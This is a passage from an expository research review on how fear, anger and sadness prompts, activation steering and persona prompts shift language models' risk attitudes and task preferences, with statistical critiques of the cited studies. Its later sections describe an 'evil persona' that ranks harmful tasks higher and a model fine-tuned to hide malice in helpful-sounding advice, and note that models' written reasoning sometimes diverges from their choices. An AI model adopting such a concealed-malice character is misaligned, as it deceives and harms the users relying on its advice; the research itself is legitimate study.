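Tak and colleagues mainly tested Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with about four billion weights, which can write out its reasoning before it answers. They also tested Qwen3-8B, two Llama 3.1 models and two versions of Olmo 3 7B. Each question offered a choice between a sure $10, $20, $50 or $100 and a gamble that paid a prize with a stated probability and otherwise nothing. The probabilities ranged from 30% to 70%, and the gamble's average payoff ranged from 15% below the sure amount to 15% above it. For example, if the sure amount is $20, the chance of winning is 40% and the gamble's average payoff is 10% higher than the sure amount, the prize is $55, because 0.4 × $55 = $22. The design has 320 such combinations.

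The researchers summarise the choices with a logistic curve,

P(gamble) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(τ(pG − S) + b))),

where τ measures how strongly the choices respond to the difference in average payoff, and b measures a general lean towards gambling or away from it. Without an emotion, and with its reasoning switched on, Qwen3-4B acted almost like a risk-neutral agent. It gambled when the average payoff exceeded the sure amount and took the money when it didn't.

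When told to feel fear, the model hardly ever gambled, whatever the terms, and milder wording did not reliably change this. When told to feel anger, it gambled even when the average payoff was below the sure amount. Steering towards fear had a smaller effect. The model gambled less, but it still gambled more often when the gamble paid more. Its choices stopped depending on the payoffs only when the steering was strong.

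Tak and colleagues conclude that prompting exaggerates the human effect, while steering comes closer to it. Fear has a modest average effect on people, but these gambles are a poor test of exaggeration because even a moderately cautious agent would refuse all 320 of them. An agent with power utility x^ρ prefers a probability p of winning G to a sure amount S only if p(G/S)^ρ > 1. The most attractive gamble had a 70% chance of winning and an average payoff 15% above the sure amount, so G/S was about 1.64, and an agent with ρ below about 0.72 would refuse it. An agent just below that threshold would value a 50% chance of $100 at about $38, which is cautious but not extreme.

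Tak and colleagues also had the model always choose the most probable next token instead of sampling, which can make a small shift look like a complete reversal.

Gambles with losses give better evidence that prompted fear has an extreme effect. The model could accept or reject an even chance of winning one amount or losing another, both between $5 and $14. The loss-aversion coefficient λ is the number of dollars of possible gain needed to offset each dollar of possible loss. Without an emotional prompt, Qwen3-4B's λ was about 1, so it weighted gains and losses about equally. Under prompted fear, it rejected every gamble, including an even chance of winning $14 or losing $5. If it was weighing gains against losses at all, its λ must have been above 2.8.

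| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | No emotion | Fear by prompt | Fear by steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a better gamble | Switches when the average payoff exceeds the sure amount | Almost never gambles | Gambles less, but more often as the payoff rises |
| Utility exponent ρ | About 1 | Below 1, unstable across wordings | Falls from about 0.95 to 0.8 as the dose rises |
| Loss aversion λ | About 1 | Cannot be estimated at medium strength | Rises from about 1 to 1.5 as the dose rises |

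Dollar amounts can illustrate the steered values. A 50% chance of $100 is worth about $48 with ρ = 0.95 and $42 with ρ = 0.8. With λ = 1.5, a possible gain of $15 is needed to balance a possible loss of $10.

This pattern does not hold in every model. Under prompted fear, Qwen3-8B gambled so rarely that the researchers could not fit a stable curve. In the reasoning version of Olmo 3, prompting sometimes separated the emotional conditions more cleanly than steering did.

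### Whether fear changed utilities or probability weights

Tak and colleagues report that fear changed both the utility of money and the weight given to probabilities. For the weights they use a function devised by the economist Drazen Prelec,

w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α),

which equals p when α and β are both 1. They fit the logistic curve first, with ρ = 1 and undistorted probabilities, then estimate α and β from certainty equivalents, and finally estimate ρ. They do not describe a joint fit.

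Fitting the probability weights and the utility curvature separately cannot show that both changed, because all of these gambles have a single prize. With Prelec's weights, the certainty equivalent of such a gamble depends on β and ρ only through β/ρ, so lowering ρ from 1 to 0.8 has the same effect as raising β from 1 to 1.25. An analyst who fits the weights and then the curvature may therefore count the same reluctance to gamble twice. A change in α would be more informative, because no change in ρ can produce the same effect, although a utility function of another shape might.

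### Unknown odds

Another of Tak and colleagues' tasks is a choice between known and unknown odds. One urn holds 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other holds 50 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Drawing a red ball pays the same amount from either urn. Most of the models almost always chose the known urn even when the prompt included no emotion, far more often than people typically do.

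In human experiments, sadness reduces this aversion to ambiguity. In Qwen3-4B, prompted sadness slightly increased it, while steering towards sadness reduced it, especially at higher stakes. Steering also moved the reasoning version of Olmo 3 in the human direction, but Qwen3-8B behaved erratically. The non-reasoning version of Olmo 3 mostly followed the order in which the options appeared, which made it seem indifferent between the urns.

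### Coherence and written reasoning

An emotion might shift a model's preferences but leave them consistent, or it might make them inconsistent. Tak and colleagues tested this with four axioms of expected utility theory: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that as the chance of the better prize in a gamble rises, the agent switches from a sure amount to the gamble just once. Independence requires that mixing the same third outcome into two gambles leaves their ranking unchanged.

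Prompting and steering both modestly lowered compliance with the axioms, and stronger inductions lowered it more. Tak and colleagues read this as partial support for the view that emotion disrupts rational choice. Because the drop was small, most of the effect on risk-taking probably came from a change in the model's preferences. The test is weakened, however, by the prompt for the continuity and independence questions, which told the model to maximise its monetary gain. Scores on those questions therefore measure how well an emotional model follows a stated goal more than whether its own altered preferences are consistent.

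Strong steering can also make a model lose track of the question. In one example, the researchers steered Qwen3-8B towards fear and offered it $100 today or $105 tomorrow. Its reasoning kept returning to whether it should name the better option or the worse one, with remarks about shaking and panic in between. A choice made after such reasoning is poor evidence that the model prefers money today.

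Written reasoning had a larger effect on coherence than emotion did. With reasoning switched off, the models often gambled at nearly the same rate whether the terms were good or bad. With it on, their choices followed the payoffs closely, and emotion shifted those choices more consistently in the direction it shifts people's. Tak and colleagues then steered Qwen3-4B only while it wrote its reasoning, not its final answer. The results were broadly similar to those from steering the whole response, which suggests that much of the emotion's influence on the choice passes through the written reasoning.

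### Anger in a card game

Ho and colleagues used the Iowa Gambling Task, the four-deck card game that Damasio's group gave to patients with frontal lobe damage. Players start with a loan of 2,000 points. Decks A and B pay 100 points per card but lose more than they earn in the long run, while decks C and D pay 50 and earn more than they lose. Losses are frequent but small in A and C, and rare but large in B and D. Players have to learn all this from the results of each draw. The usual score is the number of draws from good decks minus the number from bad ones.

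Four open-weight models played the game: GPT-oss-20b, Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each played as three kinds of agent. The Query agent sees a list of past results, the ReAct agent writes brief reasoning before each draw, and the Reflexion agent keeps and revises a written memory of its strategy. Every combination of model and agent played 18 games in each condition, with different random seeds and the good decks in varying positions. The main comparison was between anger and no emotion over the first 40 rounds, because anger had produced strong and consistent ratings in the check on the stories.

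Ho and colleagues based their study on a 2008 human experiment in which happy players improved sharply early in the game and sad players improved more gradually. They found no such average effect in the language models. Of their 48 comparisons between anger and the neutral condition, two were significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance would produce.

Their experiment could have missed moderate effects. Moving one draw from a bad deck to a good one changes the score by two points. For the Query and ReAct agents, the smallest effect the design could reliably detect in a block of 20 rounds was at most 4.6 points, or about two draws. For the Reflexion agents, it was between 6.1 and 8.0 points, or three to four draws.

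The direction of the differences also suggests that anger did some harm. The table shows how anger changed the average profit, in percentage points of the starting loan.

| Model | Query | ReAct | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | +4.7 | +5.6 | −3.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | −4.4 | −18.2 (significant) | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −13.2 | −0.4 | −6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −12.2 | −5.3 | −19.6 |

Profit fell in ten of the twelve cases, and the average change across all twelve was a drop of 6.4 points. A standard way of combining the p-values gives about 0.01 for profit and 0.04 for the score over 40 rounds, but it assumes the comparisons are independent, and they are not fully independent because the games share random seeds. Nobody planned this test in advance, either. Still, the data fit a small harmful effect at least as well as they fit no effect.

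Ho and colleagues also looked for effects of anger that depend on the situation. GPT-oss-20b as a Reflexion agent usually recovered from a bad first 20 rounds in the neutral condition, but recovered less under anger. The other models showed this pattern weakly or not at all. Anger also made Qwen2.5-7B as a Query agent settle on one deck about 11 rounds earlier, a result (p = 0.0003) that survives correction for testing twelve combinations. But anger delayed the commitment in GPT-oss-20b as the same kind of agent, and neither change clearly led to better or worse choices later. Knowing that a model has read an angry story is therefore not enough to predict how it will play.

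### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing different emotions, since Tak and colleagues' most dramatic results concern fear, while Ho and colleagues mainly tested anger. A change in risk attitude can also matter more in Tak and colleagues' lotteries, where the options have similar average payoffs, so a little extra caution changes many choices. In the card game, the good decks have both smaller losses and better long-run results. Once they have learned this, cautious and risk-neutral players will choose the same decks, and fear could even improve the score.

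How the emotion is induced probably matters too. Tak and colleagues told the model to act frightened or angry, whereas Ho and colleagues gave it a story and never asked it to act on the feeling. Ho and colleagues also sampled the answers at temperature 1, which adds noise that Tak and colleagues had removed, and they ran only 18 games per condition in each comparison.

Model size explains less, because both experiments relied mostly on small models and both included a version of Qwen3-4B. The version in the card game, however, did not reason at length before answering. Tak and colleagues found that emotional shifts were less reliable without such reasoning, so this difference may matter more than model size.

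Repeated choices could also weaken an emotion's effect, because the model can use the results of each draw as well as the opening story. But Coda-Forno and colleagues did find an effect when GPT-3.5 chose ten times between two slot machines with unknown payouts. It explored more after anxious texts than after happy ones, and it earned less. The request for each text named the emotion, which again suggests that how the emotion is induced matters more than whether choices are repeated. The study ran 1,800 games but used only three texts for each emotion, so some of the effect may come from those particular texts. Testing each type of induction with each type of task, in the same model, would settle much of this question.

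### Emotional context in larger models

Experiments on the large commercial models of 2026 have mostly measured the advice they give rather than their choices between gambles. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) tested how six such models responded to users who were about to make a premature decision. When the users expressed emotion, the models' endorsement rose by 12.9 points on average. The increase was significant in five of the six, including GPT-5.5, and was largest in Gemini Pro. The exception was Claude Opus, which started with a very low endorsement of about 8 and showed no significant change. It treated signs of vulnerability as a reason for more caution. Claude Sonnet, from the same company, did become more agreeable.

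These results show that capable models are still sensitive to emotional context, but a model that endorses an upset user's plan may be comforting the user rather than becoming more willing to take risks. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* (2026) gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro questions from patients with a brain aneurysm that had not burst. Gemini opened 85% of its answers with an expression of empathy when the patient feared a rupture, but only 40% when the patient feared the treatment. This comparison has a similar limit, because both fears concern the decision itself and so neither is incidental.

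Findings about older or smaller models also may not hold for newer or larger ones, because models differ even without an emotional prompt. According to *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026), GPT-3.5 was strongly loss-averse, while GPT-4.1 weighed losses as heavily as gains or less heavily. Results also depend on how risk attitudes are measured. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) found no significant correlation across models between answers to a risk questionnaire and choices among lotteries. Most Anthropic models seemed relatively tolerant of risk in the questionnaire and relatively averse to it in the lotteries. An emotional text may therefore change a large model's questionnaire answers without changing how it gambles.

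### Whether the model is following a hint

A model told to act frightened may refuse a gamble just because the prompt implies a frightened person would. Psychologists face a similar problem when participants guess what an experiment is about. Researchers can look for signs of such guessing when models write out their reasoning, and Tak and colleagues' examples contain many.

When Qwen3-8B had to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow after a fear prompt, its reasoning began, "The user wants me to pretend to be a human experiencing fear, right?" The model then said that fear makes people want security, and it chose the $100 today. Steering the model towards fear instead produced text that expressed the emotion directly and never mentioned an instruction. Tak and colleagues describe the contrast as "thinking about emotion" versus "emotional thinking".

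Some choices under prompted emotion make little sense as preferences. In one question, Qwen3-4B had to judge whether it was morally better to save one life for sure or to take a 25% chance of saving five lives and a 75% chance of saving three. The second option saves more lives whatever happens, so no degree of risk aversion can justify the first. After a fear prompt, the model still chose the first, citing a fear of saving nobody, which was impossible under either option. In another example, a model prompted to be angry said it was indifferent between $20 and $30 because anger would make it stop caring. In both cases, the model followed a stereotype of the emotion and disregarded the actual options.

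Sadness and ambiguity provide a more systematic test, because the human finding contradicts the stereotype that sadness makes people more wary of unknown odds. A model that only applies common beliefs about sad people should follow the stereotype, as Qwen3-4B did after a prompt. Steering moved Qwen3-4B in the opposite direction, towards the human result. This supports Tak and colleagues' suggestion that prompted models apply a folk theory of emotion while steered models do something closer to having an emotion, but the erratic results from Qwen3-8B leave the evidence far from conclusive.

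A model's written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of why it made a choice. With no emotion in the prompt, the reasoning in the $20 or $30 example concluded that the answer should be "Indifferent", but the model then chose the $30. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concluded that GPT-4.1's stated emotions during simulated gambling were "decorative as often as diagnostic". A model whose reasoning mentions the user's wishes was therefore probably following a hint, but it may have been following one even if its reasoning never mentions them.

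A steered model gets no emotional instruction, but it may still act on the stereotype. If it writes that it is scared, those words become part of the context for its choice, and it could apply the stereotype to them. Steering the reasoning alone has nearly the full effect, which is consistent with this explanation.

The hint-following account also explains an important difference between the experiments on models and those on people. Tak and colleagues note that an incidental emotion affects people more when they don't notice its source. In models, the largest shifts so far have followed prompts that name the emotion, while Ho and colleagues' unnamed anger had at most a small average effect. The comparison is loose because the two experiments differed in many other ways. A more direct test would ask the same model, without any emotional prompt, to predict what a frightened person would choose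 in each gamble. If the model's own choices after a fear prompt matched those predictions, including mistakes that no fear could justify, there would be little reason to describe the result as a mood.

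## What persona prompts do to preferences and risk attitudes

A mood changes an agent's state but leaves most of their preferences the same. Someone frightened by a film may turn down a gamble that evening, but they still prefer tea to coffee and support the same party. A persona prompt, which instructs the model to answer as a described character, may instead replace the agent with a different one. The notation u(x, s) represents both as changes in s, so it can't distinguish between them.

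### A change of mood or a change of agent

How widely preferences change is some evidence of whether a prompt acts like a mood or creates a different character. A prompt that makes a model avoid gambles but doesn't change its ranking of unrelated outcomes resembles a mood. The imitations of Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump in Mazeika and colleagues' study had utilities that barely correlated, so they look more like two people than one person in two moods. But this evidence isn't conclusive, because severe depression can change almost everything a person wants, and a persona may differ from the model's default character in only one trait.

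Researchers can also look for traces of the default character in the persona's choices. *ANIMASK* (2026) replays decisions from simulated stories without the character's description and compares the model's choices with the character's. Where they differ, the model is more cautious without the description. A judgment of how daring a character is may therefore also reflect the model's own tendencies.

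A third kind of evidence comes from the network's internal activity. If the same pattern encodes "I want this" for every character, the characters share some mechanism for valuing things, even when they value opposite things. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) similarly proposes checking whether a model uses the same mechanisms when a user asks it to play a sad character and when it expresses sadness unprompted. It also discusses the hypothesis that the helpful assistant people normally talk to is itself a character the model learned to play in training. On that view, a persona prompt replaces the assistant with another character, while an emotional prompt changes the assistant's mood.

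### Personas, reframing and control vectors

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, compared personas with two other ways of shifting a model's preferences. Its main task was a dictator game, in which the model divides a pot of money with another player and keeps everything if that player rejects the offer. A model that cares only about money should therefore offer nothing, but most of the open-weight models in the study offered about half.

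To infer a utility function from these offers, Cook and colleagues assume that offering a share p of the pot has the value

v(p) = (1 − p) − α · max(1 − 2p, 0) − β · max(2p − 1, 0).

The first term is the share the model keeps, α measures its dislike of keeping more than half, and β measures its dislike of keeping less than half. Adding Gumbel noise to the utility of each offer on a grid gives softmax choice probabilities. Maximum likelihood estimation then finds the α, β and noise level that make the observed offers most likely.

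Under this formula, the best offer is half the pot if α is above 0.5 and nothing if α is below 0.5. This is because, up to an even split, raising the offer by 10 percentage points lowers the model's monetary payoff by 0.1 and its inequality penalty by 0.2α. Llama 4 Maverick's α was about 0.17. The other models' estimates ranged from roughly 1.5 to 3.7, far above the human averages of 0.4 to 0.5 that Cook and colleagues cite for the two coefficients. Gemma 3 always offered nothing, so they couldn't estimate its parameters.

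The personas were 60 fictional Americans from a public dataset, each with an age, a job, a home town and a short character sketch. Differences between personas explained about 65% of the variance in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% in each of the other six models. Gemma 3 offered more with a persona than without one, and was more likely to be selfish when the persona had a background in business, education or science. The other models usually stayed near an even split and changed only the reasons they gave. For example, Mistral Small 3.1 offered 45% as an accountant and explained that this was practical and in keeping with professional values.

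Some of the 65% of variance explained comes from the position of the description rather than from the character. The regression included both, and moving the description between the system message and the user's message changed Gemma 3's offer by 18.5 percentage points on average. The regression also compares personas only with one another, so it would miss a change that every persona caused equally.

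A much smaller change of role had a larger effect on some models. Given the same description of the game, Mistral Small 3.1 recommended offering about 1% of the pot when it advised the player who divides it, but offered about 44% when it played that role itself.

The second intervention, prompt masking, kept the payoffs but described the game as a currency trade, in which a trader may sell a position to an institution at a discount. Both Llama 4 models then offered nothing, and other models offered less. Their utility functions need not have changed, because a discount for an institution is a different outcome from a gift to a person, and someone with fixed preferences could reasonably treat the two differently. The models' written reasoning also suggests that masking worked partly because they no longer recognised a textbook experiment on fairness.

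The third intervention was activation steering, using what Cook and colleagues call control vectors. They recorded the difference in activations between prompts such as "You are a rationally optimizing agent" and "You are a fair and equitable agent", then added it to the model's activations while it played the original game. Steering towards "rational" moved offers towards zero, and steering the other way moved them towards half. Even Gemma 3 shared equally at extreme steering strengths.

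The same three interventions had weaker and less consistent effects in a job-search task, in which an unemployed worker accepts or rejects wage offers. The lowest wage a model accepts implies a discount factor, the weight it puts on income one period later.

| Intervention | Dividing a pot | Patience in a job search |
|---|---|---|
| Biographical persona | Large differences in Gemma 3 only | Explains at most about 6% of the variance in any model |
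| Reframing | Moves offers towards zero | Raises patience in some models and lowers it in others |
| Control vector | Moves offers either way | Moves Phi 4 widely and Gemma 3 hardly at all |

Personas explained only 1% of the variance in Gemma 3's responses here, although they had strongly affected how it shared money. A model's sensitivity to personas in one task is thus a poor guide to its sensitivity in another. The control vectors also came from what were in effect very short persona descriptions. Unlike the 60 biographies, these named the disposition outright, so the model didn't have to infer how generous a 54-year-old secretary from Dallas would be.

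### Simulated respondents in four cities

Researchers need that kind of inference when they use models to stand in for survey respondents. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, tested it with lottery choices made by people in Sydney, Hong Kong, Dhaka and Nanjing. For each respondent, they told OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini the person's age, gender, education, income and city, and had each model answer the same nine or ten questions in that role. They ran each question three times and kept the majority answer.

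They summarise risk attitudes with the coefficient of relative risk aversion r, in the utility function

U(x) = x^(1−r) / (1 − r).

For r below 1, this is the power utility x^ρ with ρ = 1 − r, apart from a constant factor. An r of zero means risk-neutral, and higher values of r mean more caution.

| City | Human respondents | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | o1-mini, English | o1-mini, Chinese |
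|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.420 | 1.387 | not tested | 0.641 | not tested |
| Hong Kong | 0.765 | 1.620 | 1.654 | 0.509 | 0.390 |
| Dhaka | 0.310 | 0.825 | not tested | 0.802 | not tested |
| Nanjing | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.951 | 0.229 | 0.250 |

One of the Sydney gambles paid 20 or 0.5 with equal probability, for an average of 10.25. Its certainty equivalent is about 7.3 at the human estimate of r, 5.6 at o1-mini's, and only 1.7 at GPT-4o's. GPT-4o's simulated Australians would therefore give up most of the gamble's average payoff to avoid the risk.

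Seven of the eight comparisons in English show excess caution. The exception is o1-mini in Hong Kong, which was less risk-averse than the people it simulated. Chinese prompts made the fit worse in all four cases, although most of the original data for Hong Kong and Nanjing came from surveys in Chinese. They made o1-mini's simulated Hong Kong respondents even bolder than in English, so the effect wasn't simply added caution. Song and colleagues suggest that models trained mostly on English text miss cultural cues in Chinese. The change for GPT-4o in Nanjing, from 0.357 to 0.951, is larger than the gap between Sydney and Hong Kong residents, so the language of the prompt can matter more than where the described person lives.

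Comparing cities is difficult because the lotteries differed, but Sydney and Hong Kong used the same nine, except that Hong Kong's prizes were 100 times larger. This doesn't affect the comparison because r doesn't depend on the scale of the prizes. The Hong Kong respondents were more risk-averse than the Sydney ones by 0.35 in r. GPT-4o reproduced the direction of this difference (0.23), while o1-mini, which had the better average fit, reversed it (−0.13).

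The experiment had no condition without a persona, so the excess caution could come from the model's default attitude, from its idea of how such people behave, or from the prompt, which told the model to compare the expected income with the potential risks. *ANIMASK* found a cautious default, which is some evidence that the model's own attitude contributes. But Lim reports a bias towards risk-seeking in ChatGPT's simulated survey answers, so excess caution isn't universal.

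### Describing a person and prescribing a policy

Models respond to demographic details in a predictable direction. Lim found that ChatGPT was more risk-averse when it answered as someone who was female, older, poorer, less educated or unemployed. In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) gave a broker's investor questionnaire to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, 100 times for each persona. Higher scores mean more tolerance for risk.

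| Persona | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual investor (default) | 24.7 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| "Risk-averse" | 11.4 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| "Risk-seeking" | 39.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 |
| In their 20s | 29.9 | 24.1 | 23.3 |
| In their 50s | 19.9 | 21.1 | 15.2 |
| Below-average wealth | 13.2 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Above-average wealth | 29.6 | 31.0 | 30.8 |

Part of the effect comes from the questionnaire itself, which includes questions about investment knowledge and the assets the investor has owned. A persona with no investing experience scores low on these questions regardless of its attitude to risk.

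The effect of wealth reverses in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, where GPT-4.1 played slot machines. As a poor person with $50, it played 34 times as long as it did as a rich person with $10,000. But the rich persona was also instructed to preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk, and the poor persona to take calculated risks. These instructions probably outweighed the stereotype that poor people are careful with money.

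Some persona prompts come close to stating a policy. For a foraging task with predators, *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) used descriptions that combine an attitude with an intention, such as leaning towards the safer option whenever a choice involves risk. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) studied a game about racing to develop AI, and found that switching from the lowest to the highest of six risk personas raised the share of unsafe moves by 50.5 to 98.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Among 341 human players, by contrast, risk tolerance in an earlier paid task had almost no correlation with unsafe play (−0.015). The study concludes that a risk persona works as a policy instruction and isn't evidence of a stable risk preference.

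Even a persona that names a risk attitude can fail to produce it. In *The Persona Paradox* (2026), several medical language models answered as either a "bold" or a "cautious" emergency physician. Both personas slightly raised three models' willingness to take risks. In two of the models, the cautious physician scored higher than the bold one, for example by 0.72 to 0.69 in HuatuoGPT-72B. Liu, Tang and colleagues found in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* that models chose suitable risk levels for a persona in simple settings but did worse in complex ones. Models also differ in how much personas shift their answers. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) compared three models' environmental attitudes under assigned roles and found that Grok 4.1 shifted most and GPT 5.2 least.

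A persona may also change a model's self-reported attitude to risk without changing its behaviour. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, built steering directions from descriptions of risk-takers and from personality profiles. They tested these on two questionnaires and two games where the player turns over cards or pumps up a balloon and may lose the winnings by going too far. The directions moved questionnaire answers beyond the range of random directions in 31 of 40 tests, but moved behaviour in none of 40. Directions built from the model's own bold and cautious choices changed behaviour in all 16 tests but hardly affected questionnaire answers.

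Kocielnik and colleagues found a similar ordering when they used prompts instead of steering, so it is risky to treat Cho and colleagues' scores as predictions about gambling. The ordering also fits the large effects in the racing game, where the risk persona worked as a policy instruction. Steering directions built from explicit task instructions changed both questionnaire answers and behaviour, but they kept only 32% of their effect on behaviour after the researchers removed surface cues, such as a tendency to pick larger quantities.

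### Seven personas and one probe

Choices alone can't show whether a new persona brings its own way of valuing things or reuses the assistant's. To investigate this, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) examined the activations of two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They collected 6,000 tasks, including real user requests, competition mathematics and requests for harmful help. They gave the model two tasks at a time, and it chose one and completed it. From these choices, they fitted a Thurstonian utility to each task.

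They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that estimates a task's utility:

μ̂ = w · x + b.

Here x is the list of activations at the end of a prompt containing just one task, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. On tasks not used in training, the probe's estimates correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When Gilg and colleagues left a whole topic out of training, the correlations on that topic's tasks were still 0.83 and 0.87, which suggests that the probe does more than recognise popular topics.

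The paper measured utilities separately for seven personas on Gemma. One, called the Assistant, was the model with no persona prompt. The others were a mathematician, a strategist who wants power, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, and an evil character called Damien Kross who enjoys cruelty.

No two personas' utilities correlated above 0.51, and the evil persona's correlated with the Assistant's at −0.146. Measurement noise can't explain correlations this low, because repeated measurements of Gemma's default utilities correlated at 0.94 with the original ones in *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report from the same project. If we judge by how broadly the utilities change, these prompts produce different agents rather than moods of the Assistant.

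Yet the probe trained on the Assistant predicted the evil persona's utilities with a correlation of +0.243. If it had only measured how much the Assistant would like each task, the correlation should have been between −0.146 and zero. The persona description is in the prompt when the researchers record the activations, so the same task can get a different score under each persona. The positive correlation suggests that the direction w partly follows the preferences of whichever character is active. In all 42 combinations of a training persona and a different test persona, the probe did better than the similarity of the two personas' utilities would predict.

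A correlation of 0.243 is still weak, since it accounts for only about 6% of the variance. It may also be fragile, because the earlier report found a correlation of −0.16 when it tested an Assistant probe on the same cruel character, with different tasks and activations from a slightly different position in the prompt. Training on four personas instead of one, with the number of tasks held at 2,000, raised the average correlation on other personas from 0.49 to 0.71. We would expect this if the personas share part of a representation and a probe trained on one persona mixes the shared part with that persona's peculiarities.

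### The reversal on harmful tasks

Gilg and colleagues tested the evil persona more directly with 500 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic. They inserted an answer that complied with each request and read the probe's score at the end of the answer. As a control, they trained a second probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that converts a passage into numbers representing its content. Both probes had the same target utilities and received the same conversations.

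| Average score of harmful tasks minus harmless ones | Assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Under the evil persona, Gemma's probe scored harmful tasks above harmless ones. The encoder's scores didn't reverse, which suggests that the wording of the conversation isn't enough to cause the reversal. Aura's prompt narrowed the gap in Gemma without reversing it, so adding a persona isn't enough either.

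The control is weaker than the table suggests. The encoder's gap shrank by about two thirds, so the text itself accounts for part of the change. In a separate test with true and false statements, an instruction to lie did reverse the encoder's scores. Gilg and colleagues accept that the encoder probe picks up some evaluative information. The reversal on harmful tasks occurred only in Gemma, at the end of the answer. The gap narrowed but kept its sign at the end of the answer in Qwen and at the end of the request in both models.

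A finer test worked in both models. The researchers wrote ten-sentence biographies and changed one sentence in each, for example so that the person found talks on AI painfully dull instead of fascinating. They then compared how much each version raised the probe's score for 50 tasks. The task that matched the edited sentence showed the largest difference in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. Both versions mention the topic, so a probe that only recognised the topic would not pass.

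### Steering the personas' choices

Gilg and colleagues tested whether the direction affects choices by adding it to Gemma's activations over the words of one task and subtracting it over the words of the other. The Assistant's chance of choosing a task rose from about 1% with the strongest push against it to about 99% with the strongest push towards it. Averaged over the six other personas, the chance rose from about 5% to 95%, although the direction came from the Assistant alone. Random directions of the same size had no effect.

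The earlier report found a shift of only about 17 percentage points with a direction from layer 31. The later experiments applied the direction at layer 23, where a search across layers showed steering was most effective. The researchers chose the largest steering strength after seeing results, so the exact effect size is exploratory.

In open-ended conversation, steering strengthened whichever persona was active. On questions that invited self-reflection, positive steering raised the evil persona's average evilness rating from 3.1 to 4.9 but left the Assistant's at the bottom of the scale. The direction therefore doesn't represent a fixed set of values.

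Removing the direction from Gemma's activations left 98% to 99% of its choices unchanged, so the model must be able to compare tasks in other ways, perhaps through many directions at once. Steering barely worked on Qwen, even though the probe was more accurate there. In a pilot with ten pairs, the largest shift at strengths similar to those used on Gemma was 6 percentage points, compared with 94 on Gemma, and much stronger steering never shifted choices by more than 17 points.

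### Whether the probe measures obedience

The direction might measure how well a task fits the instructions rather than how much the model favours it. If so, a harmful task would score highly under the evil persona simply because the prompt contains instructions to be cruel. Similarly, a model told to be frightened may just be following a hint.

Gilg and colleagues reply that if the direction increased obedience to the persona prompt, boosting either task should make the evil persona choose the harmful one. Instead, the persona chose the boosted task, even when that task was helpful. This answers the claim that the direction increases obedience in general, but not a narrower version of the objection. The direction could mean "this is the task the instructions call for", in which case attaching it to a helpful task would also make the evil persona choose that task. The researchers say their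 evidence doesn't exclude every explanation based on following instructions.

Their experiments with conflicting instructions bear on the narrower version of the objection. For example, they told the model that it loved mathematics and found cheese tedious, then offered it a mathematics problem about cheese. They didn't tell it which attitude should take priority, but changes in the probe's scores still correlated with changes in the model's choices (r = 0.88). A defender of the objection could answer that the model was estimating what the prompt implied overall.

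Personas trained into a model provide a stronger test than prompted ones, because the model has no description of a character to follow. Gilg and colleagues used versions of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had each trained to have a certain character, such as sarcastic or remorseful. A probe trained on the ordinary model predicted the preferences of all eleven characters better than the ordinary model's own utilities did, though Gilg and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each character. For a version trained to hide malice in helpful-sounding advice, the ordinary model's utilities had a correlation of −0.14 with the version's utilities, while the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.25.

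But the result didn't extend to a sadistic persona trained into Qwen. The Assistant's probe predicted the sadist's utilities at −0.10, and the sadist's probe predicted the Assistant's at 0.05. Steering also failed on Qwen, so characters' preferences may be more separate in larger models. Alternatively, training may create a new preference structure while prompting reuses the old one. Testing one fine-tuned character in one large model isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

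### Looking for the Assistant underneath

Some researchers suspect that a single agent with its own preferences lies behind every persona. If that agent resembled the Assistant, a probe trained on one persona and tested on another should err towards the Assistant's preferences. Gilg and colleagues checked this in the 30 ordered pairs of personas that left out the Assistant. After they controlled for the tested persona's utilities, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.67 with the training persona's utilities and at only 0.29 with the Assistant's.

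Even the 0.29 doesn't show that the Assistant is special. Once the researchers also controlled for the training persona, the mathematician's preferences matched the remaining pattern best, and the Assistant, Aura and the strategist followed closely together. They found no clear preference that all the personas shared independently of their descriptions.

The test uses one linear probe to measure only which tasks a character likes. A model's default attitude to risk could persist under a persona even if its default task preferences don't. The caution that *ANIMASK* found beneath its characters may be an example. A direct check would estimate both risk attitudes and task utilities for the same personas and compare them with the Assistant's.

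## How the surrounding task and the conversation so far change preferences

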